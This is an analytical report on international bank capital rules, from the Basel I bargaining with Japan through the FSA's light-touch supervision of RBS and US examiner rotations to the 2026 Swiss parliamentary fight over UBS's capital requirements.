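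Fear of foreign competition also delayed a risk-based capital rule. American regulators proposed one in January 1986, but the Federal Reserve did not adopt one until March 1989. In exchange for the three-year delay, the rule covered the banks of all the countries on the committee, including those the Americans had complained about.

### Compliance on paper

The Nikkei index of Japanese share prices peaked at the end of 1989 and stood at less than half that level for much of the early 1990s. The investment bank Salomon Brothers estimated in 1991 that eleven large Japanese banks would have an average capital ratio of 8.4 percent with the index at 24,500 and 7.4 percent with it at 18,500. To protect its banks, Japan had won the right to count their gains on shares as capital, but this now meant that their capital fell with the market.

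The standard did affect banks' behavior. Ito and Sasaki, in *Impacts of the Basle Capital Standard on Japanese Banks' Behavior*, found that between 1990 and 1993 banks with lower capital ratios tended to cut their lending and issue more subordinated debt. This debt counts toward second-tier capital because its lenders are repaid only after other creditors. Japanese regulators also refused the banks' requests to renegotiate the accord. One senior official argued that leniency would make foreigners lose confidence in the Japanese financial system. In 1992, Japan wrote capital requirements into law for the first time.

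The ministry enforced the standard loosely, letting banks keep bad loans on their books in the hope that the economy would recover. This inflated the banks' reported capital. When some major banks still began to miss the standard, regulators changed how banks valued the shares they held. A 1998 law also let banks revalue their land, which Allen and Chakraborty (2007), in *Revisiting the Level Playing Field*, treat as a departure from the Basel rules.

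Chey, in *International Harmonization of Financial Regulation*, drew partly on interviews with bank regulators to study how Japan, South Korea and Taiwan adopted the accord. Banks in all three countries formally met the standard, but regulators were often so forgiving that compliance was cosmetic and banks' real strength declined. Japan's compliance stayed cosmetic, South Korea's began as cosmetic and became more effective, and Taiwan's was effective at first and then weakened.

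Chey and Tamura both attribute this soft enforcement to domestic politics. Foreign opinion gave Japanese regulators a reason to enforce the rules, but they were lenient with the banks because recognizing the banks' losses would have been painful at home.

### Safety or redistribution

The accord's stated aims were to make international banking sounder and to remove a source of unequal competition. Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, doubt that everyone gained from it. In their account, American politicians faced voters angry about a bailout and banks angry about its cost, so they proposed an international rule that would shift part of the cost to foreign banks. Other governments agreed only after the United States used its market power to make it impossible for them to carry on as before. The delayed licenses and the condition that Congress attached in 1983 both fit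 this account well.

If the accord took income from Japanese banks, their shareholders should have lost money when they learned of it. Wagster (1996), in *Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks*, tested this with share prices. Such studies estimate how much a share would normally have risen or fallen and attribute the rest of the change to the news. Wagster found that Japanese bank shareholders gained 31.63 percent, while the effect on other countries' bank shareholders was not significant, and concluded that the accord had failed to remove the Japanese banks' pricing advantage.

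The result is strong evidence against the idea that the accord moved money from Tokyo to New York, but weaker evidence of what the Americans intended. Some of the gain may have reflected relief that Japanese banks would keep their access to London and New York. Shareholders were also judging the accord before the crash, when letting banks count share gains as capital looked generous. Share-price studies also disagree about whether the accord affected other banks. *The wealth effects of the risk-based capital requirement in banking* found that large banks' shares generally fell when the Basel Committee announced its plan, and that banks short of the new minimum lost the most.

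The Japanese advantage may have survived because the 45 percent concession let Japanese banks meet the standard too cheaply. Or capital rules may never have been the main source of the advantage, since a bank with a top credit rating can borrow cheaply whatever its regulator requires. If so, American banks were losing business, as they claimed, but had misidentified the main cause.

Some evidence supports the safety reading. Before the accord, Japanese capital guidelines had little force. Afterwards, regulators and investors in many countries could compare banks by one ratio, and more than 100 countries eventually adopted the standard. But the accord also rewarded banks for shedding their safer loans, and Oatley argues that this may have left some of them less safe. The Federal Reserve estimated that the securities banks used for such purposes came to more than a quarter of the total assets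 of the ten largest American banks.

Prabhakar offers an explanation based on turf wars among the several agencies that regulate American banks, rather than on safety or foreign rivals. An international accord let the Federal Reserve present the other agencies with a text they could only accept or reject. Prabhakar thinks the turf wars mattered more to the Federal Reserve than the level playing field it talked about in public. They may well explain its enthusiasm after 1986, but they explain less well why Congress asked for an international agreement, or why the banks' complaints about foreign rivals stopped the regulators from acting alone.

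The United States faced both of the pressures in Singer's theory. The debt crisis had reduced confidence in its banks, and their Japanese rivals were less regulated. Britain clearly faced less regulated foreign rivals too, but there is less evidence that confidence in its banks fell. Neither pressure was obvious in Japan in 1987, when its banks had top ratings and were gaining customers, and Japan held back from a common standard until its access to foreign markets was at risk. West Germany also fits the theory. According to Kemmerer's *A Lost Game of Bank Bargains* (2023), its banks were relatively stable, its system of informal agreements between bankers and officials worked, and its regulators stalled because a common standard would have forced costly changes at home.

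## Basel II and light-touch supervision in London, 1999 to 2008

In 1999 the Basel Committee proposed replacing Basel I, which treated strong and weak companies alike, and in 2004 it agreed on the final version of Basel II. It kept minimum capital at 8 percent of risk-weighted assets but let large banks calculate the risk weights with their own models, provided their national regulator approved the models. How strict the rule was now depended much more on how closely supervisors checked those models, and ministers in London wanted supervision to stay light.

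### How banks set their own risk weights

Under the new method, a bank uses its records of past losses to estimate how likely each borrower is to default within a year. A Basel Committee formula turns that estimate into a capital requirement.

Suppose a bank lends 100 to a company and estimates a 1 percent chance of default. The Basel II formula is based on a year so bad that only one year in a thousand would be worse, in which about 14 percent of loans like this one are assumed to default. If the bank loses 45 percent of each loan that defaults, the standard assumption for banks that do not estimate this figure themselves, it loses 6.3. The formula subtracts 0.45, the loss the bank should expect in an average year and already allow for, then raises the remainder by about a quarter because it assumes the loan has two and a half years left to run. The bank must therefore hold 7.4 in capital,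 a little less than the 8 that Basel I required.

| Bank's estimate of the chance of default in a year | Defaults assumed in a very bad year | Capital for a loan of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 14.0 percent | 7.4 |
| 0.5 percent | 9.8 percent | 5.6 |
| 0.25 percent | 6.4 percent | 4.0 |

The committee raised all these results by 6 percent to try to keep the industry's total capital requirement about the same. Even so, each time a bank in the table halves its estimate of the chance that a borrower will default, it needs roughly a quarter less capital, so it benefits from making optimistic estimates.

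Regulators tried to counter this with a "use test", which required a bank to rely on the same estimates when it ran its business. An estimate chosen only to save capital would then also distort the bank's own decisions. According to the Financial Services Authority's *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011), a large bank could need more than a hundred models, and reviewing them took up much of the Authority's specialist staff's time in 2006 and 2007.

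### American regulators slow down

American regulators asked 26 banks to calculate how much capital they would need under Basel II, and reported the results in April 2005. The banks' combined requirement would have fallen by about 15 percent, and the median bank's by about a quarter.

According to *The Basel Accords* (Eubanks 2006), a report for Congress, US regulators in September 2005 delayed the new rules by at least a year and limited how far the rules could reduce any bank's required capital. A bank that needed 100 of capital under Basel I could go no lower than 95 in 2009, 90 in 2010 and 85 in 2011. The regulators planned to require Basel II only of the largest banks, and they kept the leverage ratio, which banks' risk models could not affect.

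American regulators slowed their adoption of Basel II while the European Union was already putting it into effect, and large American banks went into the 2008 crisis still under Basel I. This suggests that fear of foreign banks was not driving American policy, since it should have made the regulators hurry.

In the United States, competition among domestic banks did push toward weaker rules. Smaller banks would have stayed on Basel I while the largest got lower requirements. To level the playing field, the regulators proposed changes to Basel I that would also have cut the capital smaller banks needed for some assets, even though those banks might never compete with a foreign one.

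In Britain, the evidence that bank lobbying influenced supervision is clearer than the evidence that foreign competition did. Late in 2007 the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which supervised the banks, learned that the change to Basel II would reduce what major banks could count as capital by 13 percent. The banks asked for two concessions, one on how much they had to subtract from capital for expected losses. The FSA's executive committee agreed to be lenient if European law allowed it. The change on expected losses alone added £0.84 billion to the core capital that Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) reported in mid-2008. The FSA's own review team later thought there may have been "too great a willingness to respond to industry lobbying" in such cases.

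The banks also worried that the FSA would reverse the reductions in capital requirements they gained under Basel II. Pillar 2 of the accord let supervisors set extra requirements for individual banks. The FSA promised in advance not to use this power to "claw back" reductions that came from the new formula.

These were favors to banks, and there is little evidence that foreign rivals prompted them. Lobbying is only part of the explanation, because central bankers and regulators in many countries sincerely thought Basel II was a sophisticated improvement. Few of them asked whether banks would hold enough capital overall.

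### Ministers and the FSA

RBS failed in October 2008. The government put £45.5 billion into the bank to keep it open, and three years later its stake was worth about £20 billion. The FSA investigated its own conduct, and its report is the most detailed official account of how concern for a financial center can affect supervision.

The FSA was responsible for the soundness of banks and for the way some 25,000 firms treated their customers. Its governing law, the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, required it to take the United Kingdom's competitive position into account. This was a weaker requirement than the competitiveness objective that Parliament gave the FSA's successors in 2023.

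Ministers publicly supported light-touch supervision. In May 2005 Gordon Brown, then in charge of the Treasury, promised a new approach to regulation that would be "not just a light touch but a limited touch". Two days later the prime minister, Tony Blair, complained that heavy-handed supervision by the Financial Services Authority was hindering innovation. In June 2006 Ed Balls, a Treasury minister, said nothing should put the light-touch system at risk.

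Callum McCarthy, the FSA's chairman, replied to Blair in a letter in June 2005. As evidence of the FSA's restraint, he wrote that only six of its staff supervised HSBC, one of the world's largest banks, while American regulators assigned many times more people to banks of that size. The FSA's board saw the letter and did not object.

McCarthy's letter is the best single piece of evidence in this report. In it, the head of a safety regulator presented a shortage of supervisors to a politician as an achievement. He wrote it three years before the crisis, so he was not trying to excuse a failure.

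### How RBS was supervised

RBS was also very large, with 226,400 employees and offices in more than 50 countries at the end of 2007. The team that supervised it was about the size of HSBC's and shrank as the bank's risks grew.

| Date | FSA staff supervising RBS |
|---|---|
| January 2005 | 7 |
| October 2006 | 7.5 |
| September 2007 | 5 |
| October 2007 | 4.5 |
| October 2008 | 7 |
| June 2011 | 23 |

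The drop in 2007 came from a policy of "fewer, better staff", under which the FSA merged its RBS and Barclays teams. One person then covered investment banking at both banks. That person left in September 2007, and the FSA did not hire a replacement until the end of April 2008. In the meantime, a colleague did the work on top of other duties.

During those months RBS led the takeover of ABN AMRO, a Dutch bank, which was the largest cross-border deal in banking history. In April 2007 ABN AMRO gave RBS "two lever arch folders and a CD" to inspect. RBS paid mostly with borrowed money, much of it short-term. The law did not require RBS to seek the FSA's approval, and the FSA spent more effort on which country's regulator would be in charge if Barclays won the bidding instead than on whether RBS could bear the risk.

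From 2006 the FSA also had a formal policy of granting a "regulatory dividend" to banks it judged cooperative and well managed. The dividend might mean fewer inspections or a lower capital requirement. RBS received one in 2006 and again in 2007. The number of problems the FSA told RBS to fix fell from 42 in 2005 to 16 in 2007.

Senior people at the FSA paid little attention to whether banks were sound. Its board discussed 61 major topics between January 2006 and July 2007, and only one concerned bank soundness. Many of the others concerned the treatment of customers, after a series of scandals over the sale of pensions and mortgages.

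### Thin capital that met the rule

In February 2006 the chief executive of RBS announced that the bank would spend £1 billion buying back its own shares, explaining that "we don't like carrying more capital than we need to". RBS's assets rose from 25 times its top-tier capital at the end of 2004 to 42 times at the end of 2007. At 42 times, a fall of about 2.4 percent in the value of the assets would have wiped out that capital.

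Yet RBS reported total capital of 11.2 percent of risk-weighted assets at the end of 2007, well above the 8 percent minimum. Much of this was in forms such as preference shares and long-term debt, which did little to absorb losses while the bank was still running. Both Basel I and Basel II allowed a bank to meet the minimum with common equity of as little as 2 percent of risk-weighted assets.

The FSA's review team recalculated the figure under Basel III, the tougher standard that followed the crisis. RBS's best-quality capital was about 2 percent of risk-weighted assets, compared with an average of 5.7 percent at five other big British banks. Basel III sets a floor of 4.5 percent, and the largest banks need as much as 9.5 percent to pay dividends freely. These rules did not exist in 2007, so the recalculation shows what the old standard missed rather than what a supervisor should have known.

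The team found no evidence that RBS ever broke the minimum requirement, and it concluded that weak supervision mattered less to the failure than the weak global standard did. The standard's weakness went back to the bargaining in 1987 over what counted as capital. The level of the written rule changed little for RBS before the crisis, since Basel II reached it only in January 2008, but the FSA's scrutiny of the bank weakened between 2005 and 2007.

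The FSA could have required more capital, since it already set a separate requirement for each bank. It considered a cap on RBS's commercial property lending in 2005 but decided that the bank's own board should judge such risks. The review team doubted that using individual requirements more heavily would have saved RBS. Blocking the ABN AMRO takeover might have done more, and the team thought the FSA could arguably have found a way to do so.

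The economists predicted that a common minimum capital ratio would push competition into supervision, where foreigners see less. London partly fits that prediction. Enforcement loosened there while the headline ratio stayed the same, but British ministers openly advertised the loosening as a reason to do business in London.

### Would tougher supervision have been possible?

The review team thought it "almost certain" that proposals for higher capital or closer supervision before the summer of 2007 would have brought complaints about harm to London's competitiveness. The FSA's leaders made no such proposals, so this is a judgement about what would have happened. If it is right, the largest effect of fear of foreign competition was to discourage officials from proposing stricter rules.

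There is reason to be suspicious of the claim that politicians would not have allowed stricter supervision, since it comes from the regulator that failed and helps to excuse the failure. Some facts support it, though. The FSA's chairman in 2011 had taken office in September 2008, so the earlier decisions were not the chairman's own. The report also places responsibility on the FSA's own managers, and the speeches and the letter to Blair date from before the crisis. Former board members told the review team that they had accepted political limits on going beyond international rules, but they too were looking back on a failure in which they had played a part.

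A more serious difficulty is that the FSA had another reason for leaving banks alone. Its leaders believed that financial innovation had made the system safer by spreading risk to those best able to bear it. Many people with no financial center to promote believed the same. The review team cites a 2006 International Monetary Fund report as an example, and adds that most bank shareholders shared this view. American officials were also fairly optimistic in the spring of 2007 that trouble in risky mortgages would not spread. A regulator who believes the system has become safer will assign few staff to supervise banks, even without pressure from ministers.

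The timing also favors the explanation that supervisors wrongly believed banks were safe. From late 2007 the FSA became much more demanding, and in April 2008 it pushed RBS to raise £12 billion from its shareholders. London still faced foreign competition, but that belief had collapsed. Political pressure had probably eased too, though, so the change does not rule out fear of competition as a cause of the earlier light-touch supervision.

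If the FSA had been lenient to keep mobile business in London, the big international banks should have received the lightest supervision. Northern Rock, a mortgage lender in the north of England that suffered a run in September 2007, had little business that could move abroad. Yet FSA supervisors held eight regular meetings with it between January 2005 and August 2007, compared with 83 with RBS from 2005 to 2007. They gave Northern Rock no list of problems to fix and planned to leave three years between full assessments instead of two. A smaller bank would naturally get less attention, but this does not look like favoritism toward banks with foreign competitors.

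HBOS, formed in 2001 by the merger of Halifax and Bank of Scotland, lent mainly to British households and property companies, and needed public money in October 2008. A 2015 report by the two regulators that replaced the FSA held the bank's directors chiefly responsible, but also found that the FSA had put too few people on large banks, paid too little attention to the quality of their loans and funding, and worked under political pressure for a light touch. This confirms that the FSA's treatment of RBS was a general practice. It is weaker evidence that foreign competition was the cause, because most of HBOS's business would have stayed in Britain under stricter supervision.

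Fear of foreign competition probably reinforced light-touch supervision. Officials who thought banks were safe had no reason to resist ministers who wanted the banks left alone. Anyone at the FSA with doubts would have had to argue against both the prevailing economics and the government.

### The same banks under two examiners

No one can observe how RBS would have fared under a stricter supervisor in 2005, but a feature of US banking law comes close to testing the effect of a stricter supervisor. State and federal supervisors share responsibility for banks chartered by a state government. A 1994 law aimed at reducing paperwork led them to take turns examining these banks, with examinations every year, or every eighteen months for smaller banks.

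Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used these rotations to compare how strictly the two groups apply identical rules. Banks ordinarily choose their regulator by choosing their charter, so a lenient regulator might have different kinds of banks. Under the rotation, a schedule determines who examines a bank, so the same bank can be compared under both groups.

Examiners end each visit by rating the bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The rating covers capital, the quality of loans, management, earnings, access to cash and exposure to market swings. It affects what the bank pays for deposit insurance and whether it can open branches or merge. The study covered examinations from 1996 to 2010.

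Federal examiners were consistently tougher than state examiners. They made 62 percent of all downgrades and 69 percent of downgrades into the three worst categories. State examiners made 55 percent of the upgrades, which partly reversed the federal downgrades. The gap was widest in the rating for management, where examiners have the most room for judgment.

The same bank also reported more bad loans, lower profits and a higher capital ratio when a federal examiner was in charge, but it did not lend less. Some banks began adjusting their books in the six months before a federal visit, which suggests that they knew what to expect. If banks did adjust in advance, the measured gap understates the real difference between examiners.

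Agarwal and colleagues also studied the start of the rotation, when federal examiners went from visiting every year to visiting every other time. State-chartered banks then got better ratings and reported fewer bad loans than similar banks whose supervision had not changed. Sharing the job reduced the influence of the tougher federal examiners.

States whose examiners were most lenient compared with federal examiners also had more bank failures, and their banks had repaid less of the government money they received in the 2008 crisis. Banks were more likely to become seriously distressed if state examiners had rated them much more favorably than federal examiners had. These are correlations, and the researchers acknowledge that they would need further assumptions to call them causal. The published version of *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014) claims only that such inconsistency "may" make regulation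 less effective.

### What the American study can say about rivalry

The strongest predictor of leniency was the local economy. Where unemployment was higher by a typical amount, the gap between state and federal ratings was about 50 percent wider. State examiners appear to have gone easy on banks to protect local jobs and lending. States with more experienced staff, and those that spent more of their budgets on training examiners, were less lenient, so some of the leniency came from a lack of skill. An earlier draft by Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012) also listed industry capture as a partial explanation, but the later version found no support for corruption, including the idea that examiners go easy on banks they hope to work for.

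Both findings are relevant to London. The FSA had few specialists for banks as complex as RBS, and ministers saw finance as an industry that Britain needed to keep. A supervisor can be lenient to protect local jobs even when there is no foreign rival, so officials who cite "competitiveness" may sometimes have the same motive. But state examiners were most lenient when the economy was bad, whereas the FSA was most lenient in a boom and became stricter once the trouble started.

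The study measures leniency well but barely measures rivalry between regulators. The researchers say their findings cannot settle whether competing regulators are a good idea. They compare state and federal supervisors within one country, who share a legal system and a deposit insurance fund. The banks were also small. Those that rotated between state examiners and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had average assets of $95 million in 1996, while RBS had risk-weighted assets of £609 billion at the end of 2007.

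States with softer examiners also had more new banks, whether newly founded or moved from elsewhere, which hints at competition. Banks may have gone where supervision was gentle, or examiners may have gone easy on a young and growing industry, and the data are consistent with either explanation.

Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, is a clearer case from the same period. In 2007 it changed its legal form, which brought it under the Office of Thrift Supervision, after its previous regulators had begun to look harder at how it valued homes and at some of its riskier loans. The same office supervised Washington Mutual, which became the largest bank failure in American history. Congressional investigators blamed that failure largely on delays caused by disagreements between the office and the federal deposit insurer. Countrywide could change regulators without moving its customers or branches,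 whereas RBS would have had to move its headquarters to another country.

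## Countries that went above the Basel minimum after 2008

After the 2008 crisis, several governments set bank capital requirements above the new international minimum, even though banks could still move business abroad and their lobbyists still warned that strict rules would help foreign rivals. These cases are the main evidence from banking against a race to the bottom, although some of the extra strictness was smaller than it appeared from the headline numbers.

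### The new minimum and who exceeded it

In 2010 the Basel Committee agreed on Basel III, which raised the minimum for common equity (mainly shareholders' money and retained profits) from 2 to 4.5 percent of risk-weighted assets. Banks also need a buffer of 2.5 percent, and a bank that uses it faces limits on its dividends (Howarth and Quaglia 2016, *The Comparative Political Economy of Basel III in Europe*). The practical minimum is therefore 7 percent, or 10.5 percent including weaker kinds of capital. Basel III also introduced a leverage ratio of 3 percent, and the committee later added a surcharge of 1 to 2.5 percent of risk-weighted assets for the world's largest banks.

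Switzerland and the United States both asked more of their largest banks. The table shows what they had announced by the summer of 2015.

| Requirement for the largest banks | Basel III | Switzerland | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common equity, percent of risk-weighted assets | 8 to 9.5 | 10 | 8 to 11.5 |
| Total capital, percent of risk-weighted assets | 11.5 to 13 | 19 | 11.5 to 15 |
| Leverage ratio, percent | 3 | 3 | 5 |

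Swiss banks could meet up to 9 of the 19 points with bonds that convert into shares, or lose their value, when the bank gets into trouble. The American range reflects a surcharge of 1 to 4.5 percent, which the Federal Reserve calculated with its own formula.

The American leverage ratio was less strict than it looked, because American accounting rules let banks report fewer assets. Walter estimates that a 5 percent requirement at Goldman Sachs might amount to only 2.65 percent under the international rules. In April 2014 American regulators proposed to count assets as the Basel Committee did, which would close much of the gap. American law was clearly stricter than Basel on banks' use of their own risk models. A large bank could not use its models to lower its capital requirement below the level set by standard risk weights, whereas the Basel floor at the time was 80 percent of an older requirement.

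Some countries already exceeded the Basel minimum before 2008. By Walter's count, 32 of 98 countries required more total capital than Basel did in 1999, and 53 of 132 did in 2010. Most were fairly poor, and weak supervision can make a high requirement meaningless, as it did in Indonesia. Singapore is a better test because its supervisors had a reputation for independence. In 1992 it required 12 percent, all in top-tier capital, over the objections of local bankers. Between 1998 and 2007 it halved its top-tier requirement but stayed modestly above the minimum.

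### Why some governments went further

Walter explains the variation in strictness mostly by domestic factors. A government whose banks are too large for it to rescue has good reason to want more capital in them, and Switzerland had just bailed out UBS. Before the crisis, Swiss banks already had to hold 20 percent more capital than the Basel minimum (9.6 percent instead of 8), and that had not been enough. Swiss banks also manage the savings of wealthy people, who may prefer a bank that looks safe, so strictness could attract business.

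Walter doubts that the banks strongly supported strict rules, since they showed no enthusiasm for a stricter leverage ratio. The two big Swiss banks had an average leverage ratio of 2.3 percent, lower than their foreign peers. The strictness of the Swiss rules depended on measuring capital against risk-weighted assets, which banks have ways to reduce.

In the United States, the strictest rules applied only to the eight largest banks, and the lobby for small banks supported them. Republican politicians, who might otherwise have sided with Wall Street, faced a grassroots movement angry about bailouts. A large trading loss at JP Morgan also made it harder to argue that the best-run banks could manage their own risks. Rivalry between small and large American banks had pushed regulators toward lower requirements under Basel II, but it helped raise them after the crisis. Still, a Senate bill that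 would have set the leverage ratio for large banks at 8 to 15 percent never got out of committee.

China announced stricter rules and then retreated. In August 2011 its regulator said it would require common equity of 5 percent, plus another 1 percent for the five biggest banks, which would have to comply by the end of 2013. This was ambitious for a country where banks that met even Basel I held 0.6 percent of the banking system's assets in 2003. Walter, who interviewed Chinese officials and bankers, gives two main motives. The government had used the banks to stimulate the economy after 2008, which left them with doubtful loans to local authorities. Officials also worried that the United States and Europe would not adopt Basel III, and did not want to give them an excuse by hesitating.

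As growth slowed, the Chinese government postponed the deadline to the end of 2018. The delay weakened the rules, but foreign competition seems to have had little to do with it. The delay may not have reduced safety much either, since Chinese banks already had an average common equity ratio of 10 percent in 2012. Walter adds that by then Western countries were less likely to abandon Basel III, so China had less reason to set an example.

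### Why Germany and France resisted

Howarth and Quaglia studied the positions that British, German and French regulators took while negotiating Basel III, using interviews and more than a hundred responses to the Basel Committee's consultations. They argue that each regulator was trying to keep banks stable, competitive and lending to the economy. How much these aims conflicted depended on how the country's banks were funded and how much its companies relied on bank credit.

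British banks had raised a lot of capital between 2007 and 2009, partly from the government. A high common minimum would therefore cost them little and might help them against weaker European rivals, so British regulators had a competitive reason to favor strict rules. One senior British bank representative said the banks would have preferred lower requirements but could live with the new ones. The British Bankers' Association still worried that American and Chinese banks might escape the rules.

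Germany's biggest banks were short of capital, and much of what they had was in hybrid instruments, which resemble both debt and shares. The committee wanted to exclude these instruments. In September 2010 German regulators refused to endorse the committee's document until the committee changed it. French banks counted the capital of their insurance subsidiaries toward their own requirements, so the same money protected both businesses on paper. The International Monetary Fund estimated that banning this practice would reduce French banks' top-tier capital by 28.9 percent. Basel III banned the practice, but the European Union's version allowed it.

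These objections weakened the common minimum and delayed its full effect until 2019. Fear of competition was probably part of the reason, but it is hard to separate from the simpler worry that banks short of capital may cut their lending. That hurts a country whose companies depend on bank loans, even if no foreign bank gains. Walter makes a similar point about bank-dependent economies, including Japan's.

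On Dell'Ariccia and Marquez's reasoning, the level of the common minimum suggests that some countries joined unwillingly, as with Basel I. The minimum was lower than Switzerland, Britain and the United States had wanted, and all three later exceeded it in some respect. Britain, for example, required common equity of 10 percent from the parts of its large banks that serve households and small firms, although its government rejected a proposal to raise their leverage ratio to 4.06 percent.

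### How the Basel Committee checks national rules

In 2012 the Basel Committee began publishing reviews of how its members had written Basel III into law. Review teams compare national rules with the Basel text, topic by topic, and award a grade of compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant. Walter notes that the committee tells its teams to ignore rules that are stricter than the standard. A country also cannot make up for a lax rule in one area with a strict one in another.

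In December 2014 the Basel Committee graded the United States largely compliant and the European Union materially non-compliant. The EU's worst result concerned derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. European banks did not need capital to cover the risk that derivatives they had sold to ordinary companies would lose value as those companies' finances weakened. The EU kept this exemption after the review. The committee can embarrass governments by publishing grades, but it cannot punish them.

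### When lending moves to foreign branches

A country that goes above the minimum may lose some of the benefit through leakage, which occurs when lenders the rule doesn't cover replace the loans it discourages. In Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek's British study, foreign banks' branches replaced about a third of the lending that British-regulated banks cut. This did not require any foreign government to lower its standards, because the branches followed their home countries' rules, which had not changed.

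Leakage can discourage a government from raising capital requirements, since some of the lost business goes to foreign banks and some of the risk stays in the country. The British study also covers only one country in the years before the crisis, and a large increase in requirements might drive more business to branches than the modest increases it measured.

One remedy is to regulate foreign branches more like local banks, and Walter reports that British and American authorities moved in that direction. Another is reciprocity, under which a host country's requirement also applies to foreign banks that lend there. Basel III uses reciprocity for the countercyclical buffer, an extra capital requirement that each country can set between zero and 2.5 percent. Countries can raise the buffer when credit booms and release it in a downturn.

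If Britain sets the buffer at 2 percent and Germany leaves it at zero, the German regulator must still make its banks apply the British buffer to their British loans. A German bank that does a quarter of its lending in Britain therefore needs a buffer of 0.5 percent overall. At the prices in the earlier examples, a 2 percent buffer adds 0.12 percentage points to the cost of a loan. Without reciprocity, the German bank's London branch would not bear that extra cost on a loan to a British company and could undercut British banks by that amount.

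Reciprocity also reduces the advantage a government can give its own banks by being lax. If Germany cuts its buffer, German banks get no advantage in Britain, and British banks lending in Germany get the same relief as German ones. The buffer works like a market-access rule because it depends on where the borrower is. But countries need not reciprocate the part of a buffer above 2.5 percent, and the scheme does not cover investors who lend to companies by buying bonds. The permanent requirements for the largest banks, including the Swiss ones, still depend on where the bank is based.

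In 2018 Nordea, the biggest Nordic bank, moved its headquarters from Stockholm to Helsinki, saying it wanted the same rules as its European competitors. The move made its Swedish business a branch of a Finnish bank. Sweden then rewrote an extra capital requirement for mortgages so that other countries could apply it to their own banks' loans on Swedish homes. The European Systemic Risk Board, which coordinates such measures, recommended that they do so.

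### Switzerland after Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse, the second-largest Swiss bank, collapsed in March 2023, and UBS took it over at the government's urging. Credit Suisse had faced some of the world's highest headline requirements, but its regulator had weakened them through delay and soft enforcement without lowering the headline figure. One concession, known as the regulatory filter, kept some falls in the value of the bank's subsidiaries out of its capital figures, and another gave it ten years to meet the requirements for its foreign subsidiaries. UBS's *Swiss TBTF discussion* (2026), a briefing against the government's new proposals, says that without the filter the parent bank would have missed its requirements as early as 2021. UBS has an interest in blaming the concessions instead of the law, but a parliamentary inquiry also found that they delayed corrective action.

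The government thinks the law is also at fault. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Too-big-to-fail regulations* (2026), a Swiss parent bank can fund around half the value of its foreign subsidiaries with debt. If the subsidiaries lose value, the parent's capital falls by the whole loss, but its capital requirement falls by only part of it.

Suppose a parent needs capital of 60 for its own business and owns subsidiaries worth 100. In a crisis their value falls to 40.

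| Common equity required for the subsidiaries | Parent's capital before | After the loss of 60 | Needed for the subsidiaries now | Left for a business that needs 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 percent (current law) | 105 | 45 | 18 | 27 |
| 90 percent | 150 | 90 | 36 | 54 |
| 100 percent | 160 | 100 | 40 | 60 |

A bank in trouble could sell fully backed foreign subsidiaries at a loss without weakening the parent, which Credit Suisse could not do. The government's bill of April 2026 would therefore require the parent to back them fully with common equity. WealthBriefing reports that the requirement would start at 65 percent and rise to 100 percent over seven years. By official estimates, UBS would need about $20 billion more common equity in its parent bank, but its existing capital would cover all but about $9 billion of that.

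The government did make concessions elsewhere, dropping plans to require full backing for software and for deferred tax assets, which are expected savings on future tax bills. Most respondents to its consultation had opposed these plans, and it acknowledged that the rule on tax assets would have been unusual internationally. The central bank and the financial regulator supported the final package.

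### The bank's case and the threat to leave

UBS puts the extra requirement at $22 billion and the annual cost at $1.6 billion, about 11 percent of its pre-tax profit at the pace of the first half of 2026. It argues that no competing financial center requires full backing and that other major jurisdictions, including the United States, are loosening their rules. UBS also thinks the government is insuring against an unrealistic event, since all its foreign businesses would have to become worthless at once. It has about $98 billion in bonds that could be converted into capital in an emergency.

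The government and UBS also disagree about how strict Swiss rules already are. The government says the changes would give UBS a common equity ratio of 15.5 percent, in line with its international peers. UBS says it needs about 10 percent more capital than its competitors for the same risks because Switzerland applies the latest Basel rules more fully than other countries do.

UBS also disputes the argument that shareholders accept a lower return from a safer bank. It says that for 13 years its shareholders have wanted a return of about 10 percent a year, although its capital has grown a great deal. This is relevant evidence, but interest rates and the bank itself also changed over those years, and either could have hidden the effect. UBS points out that Hong Kong overtook Switzerland in 2025 as the leading center for managing foreigners' wealth. That shows real competition, but it happened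 before the proposed rules took effect.

In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that UBS's chairman had discussed a move to the United States with the American Treasury secretary. Days later, Bloomberg's *Ermotti Says Talk UBS Threatening to Leave Switzerland 'Absurd'* (2025) quoted Sergio Ermotti, the bank's chief executive, denying that UBS had ever threatened to leave. Cevian Capital, a shareholder, said UBS would have "no other realistic option" than to leave if the proposals survived unchanged. FStech's *UBS signals commitment to Switzerland as talks surface over potential US move* reports that some in the industry saw the talk of moving as a negotiating tactic. *Bakslag för UBS* (Colliander, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the bank discussed moving its legal home, perhaps by merging with a foreign bank, and that in October another shareholder, Artisan Partners, urged it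 to leave.

UBS's threat to leave is more credible than a drug company's would be. The requirement falls on a Swiss parent that owns foreign subsidiaries, so a foreign parent would escape it and could still serve Swiss customers through a Swiss subsidiary. If UBS left, Switzerland would lose jobs and tax revenue, but its taxpayers would no longer stand behind most of the bank's foreign business. Switzerland would then be much like the strict country in the earlier table, whose rival's taxpayers bear the failures. Haufler and Maier's model suggests that a country with a recent bailout would more readily accept those losses to reduce its risk, and the Swiss votes in 2026 tend to support this.

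On August 31 a committee of the upper house of parliament proposed a softer rule that would allow half the backing to consist of Additional Tier 1 bonds, which absorb losses when a bank is in trouble. Swissinfo's *Grudging UBS support for capital compromise before vote* (2026) reported that Ermotti called using these bonds "bearable". On September 23 the full upper house rejected the compromise and voted 29 to 16 for 90 percent backing in common equity, according to trend.at's *UBS-Niederlage in Kapitalstreit in Schweizer Parlament* (2026).

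The economic committee of the lower house also chose 90 percent on November 24, by 13 votes to 12, with a large minority preferring 80. It rejected the government's 100 percent by 17 to 7. UBS estimated that the 90 percent rule would require about $16 billion of extra capital. Its warnings about competition may have helped to cut the requirement by a tenth, but UBS did not get the much larger reduction it wanted. Left-wing parties opposed softening the rules, and the Social Democrats hinted that they might demand a referendum if parliament did so.

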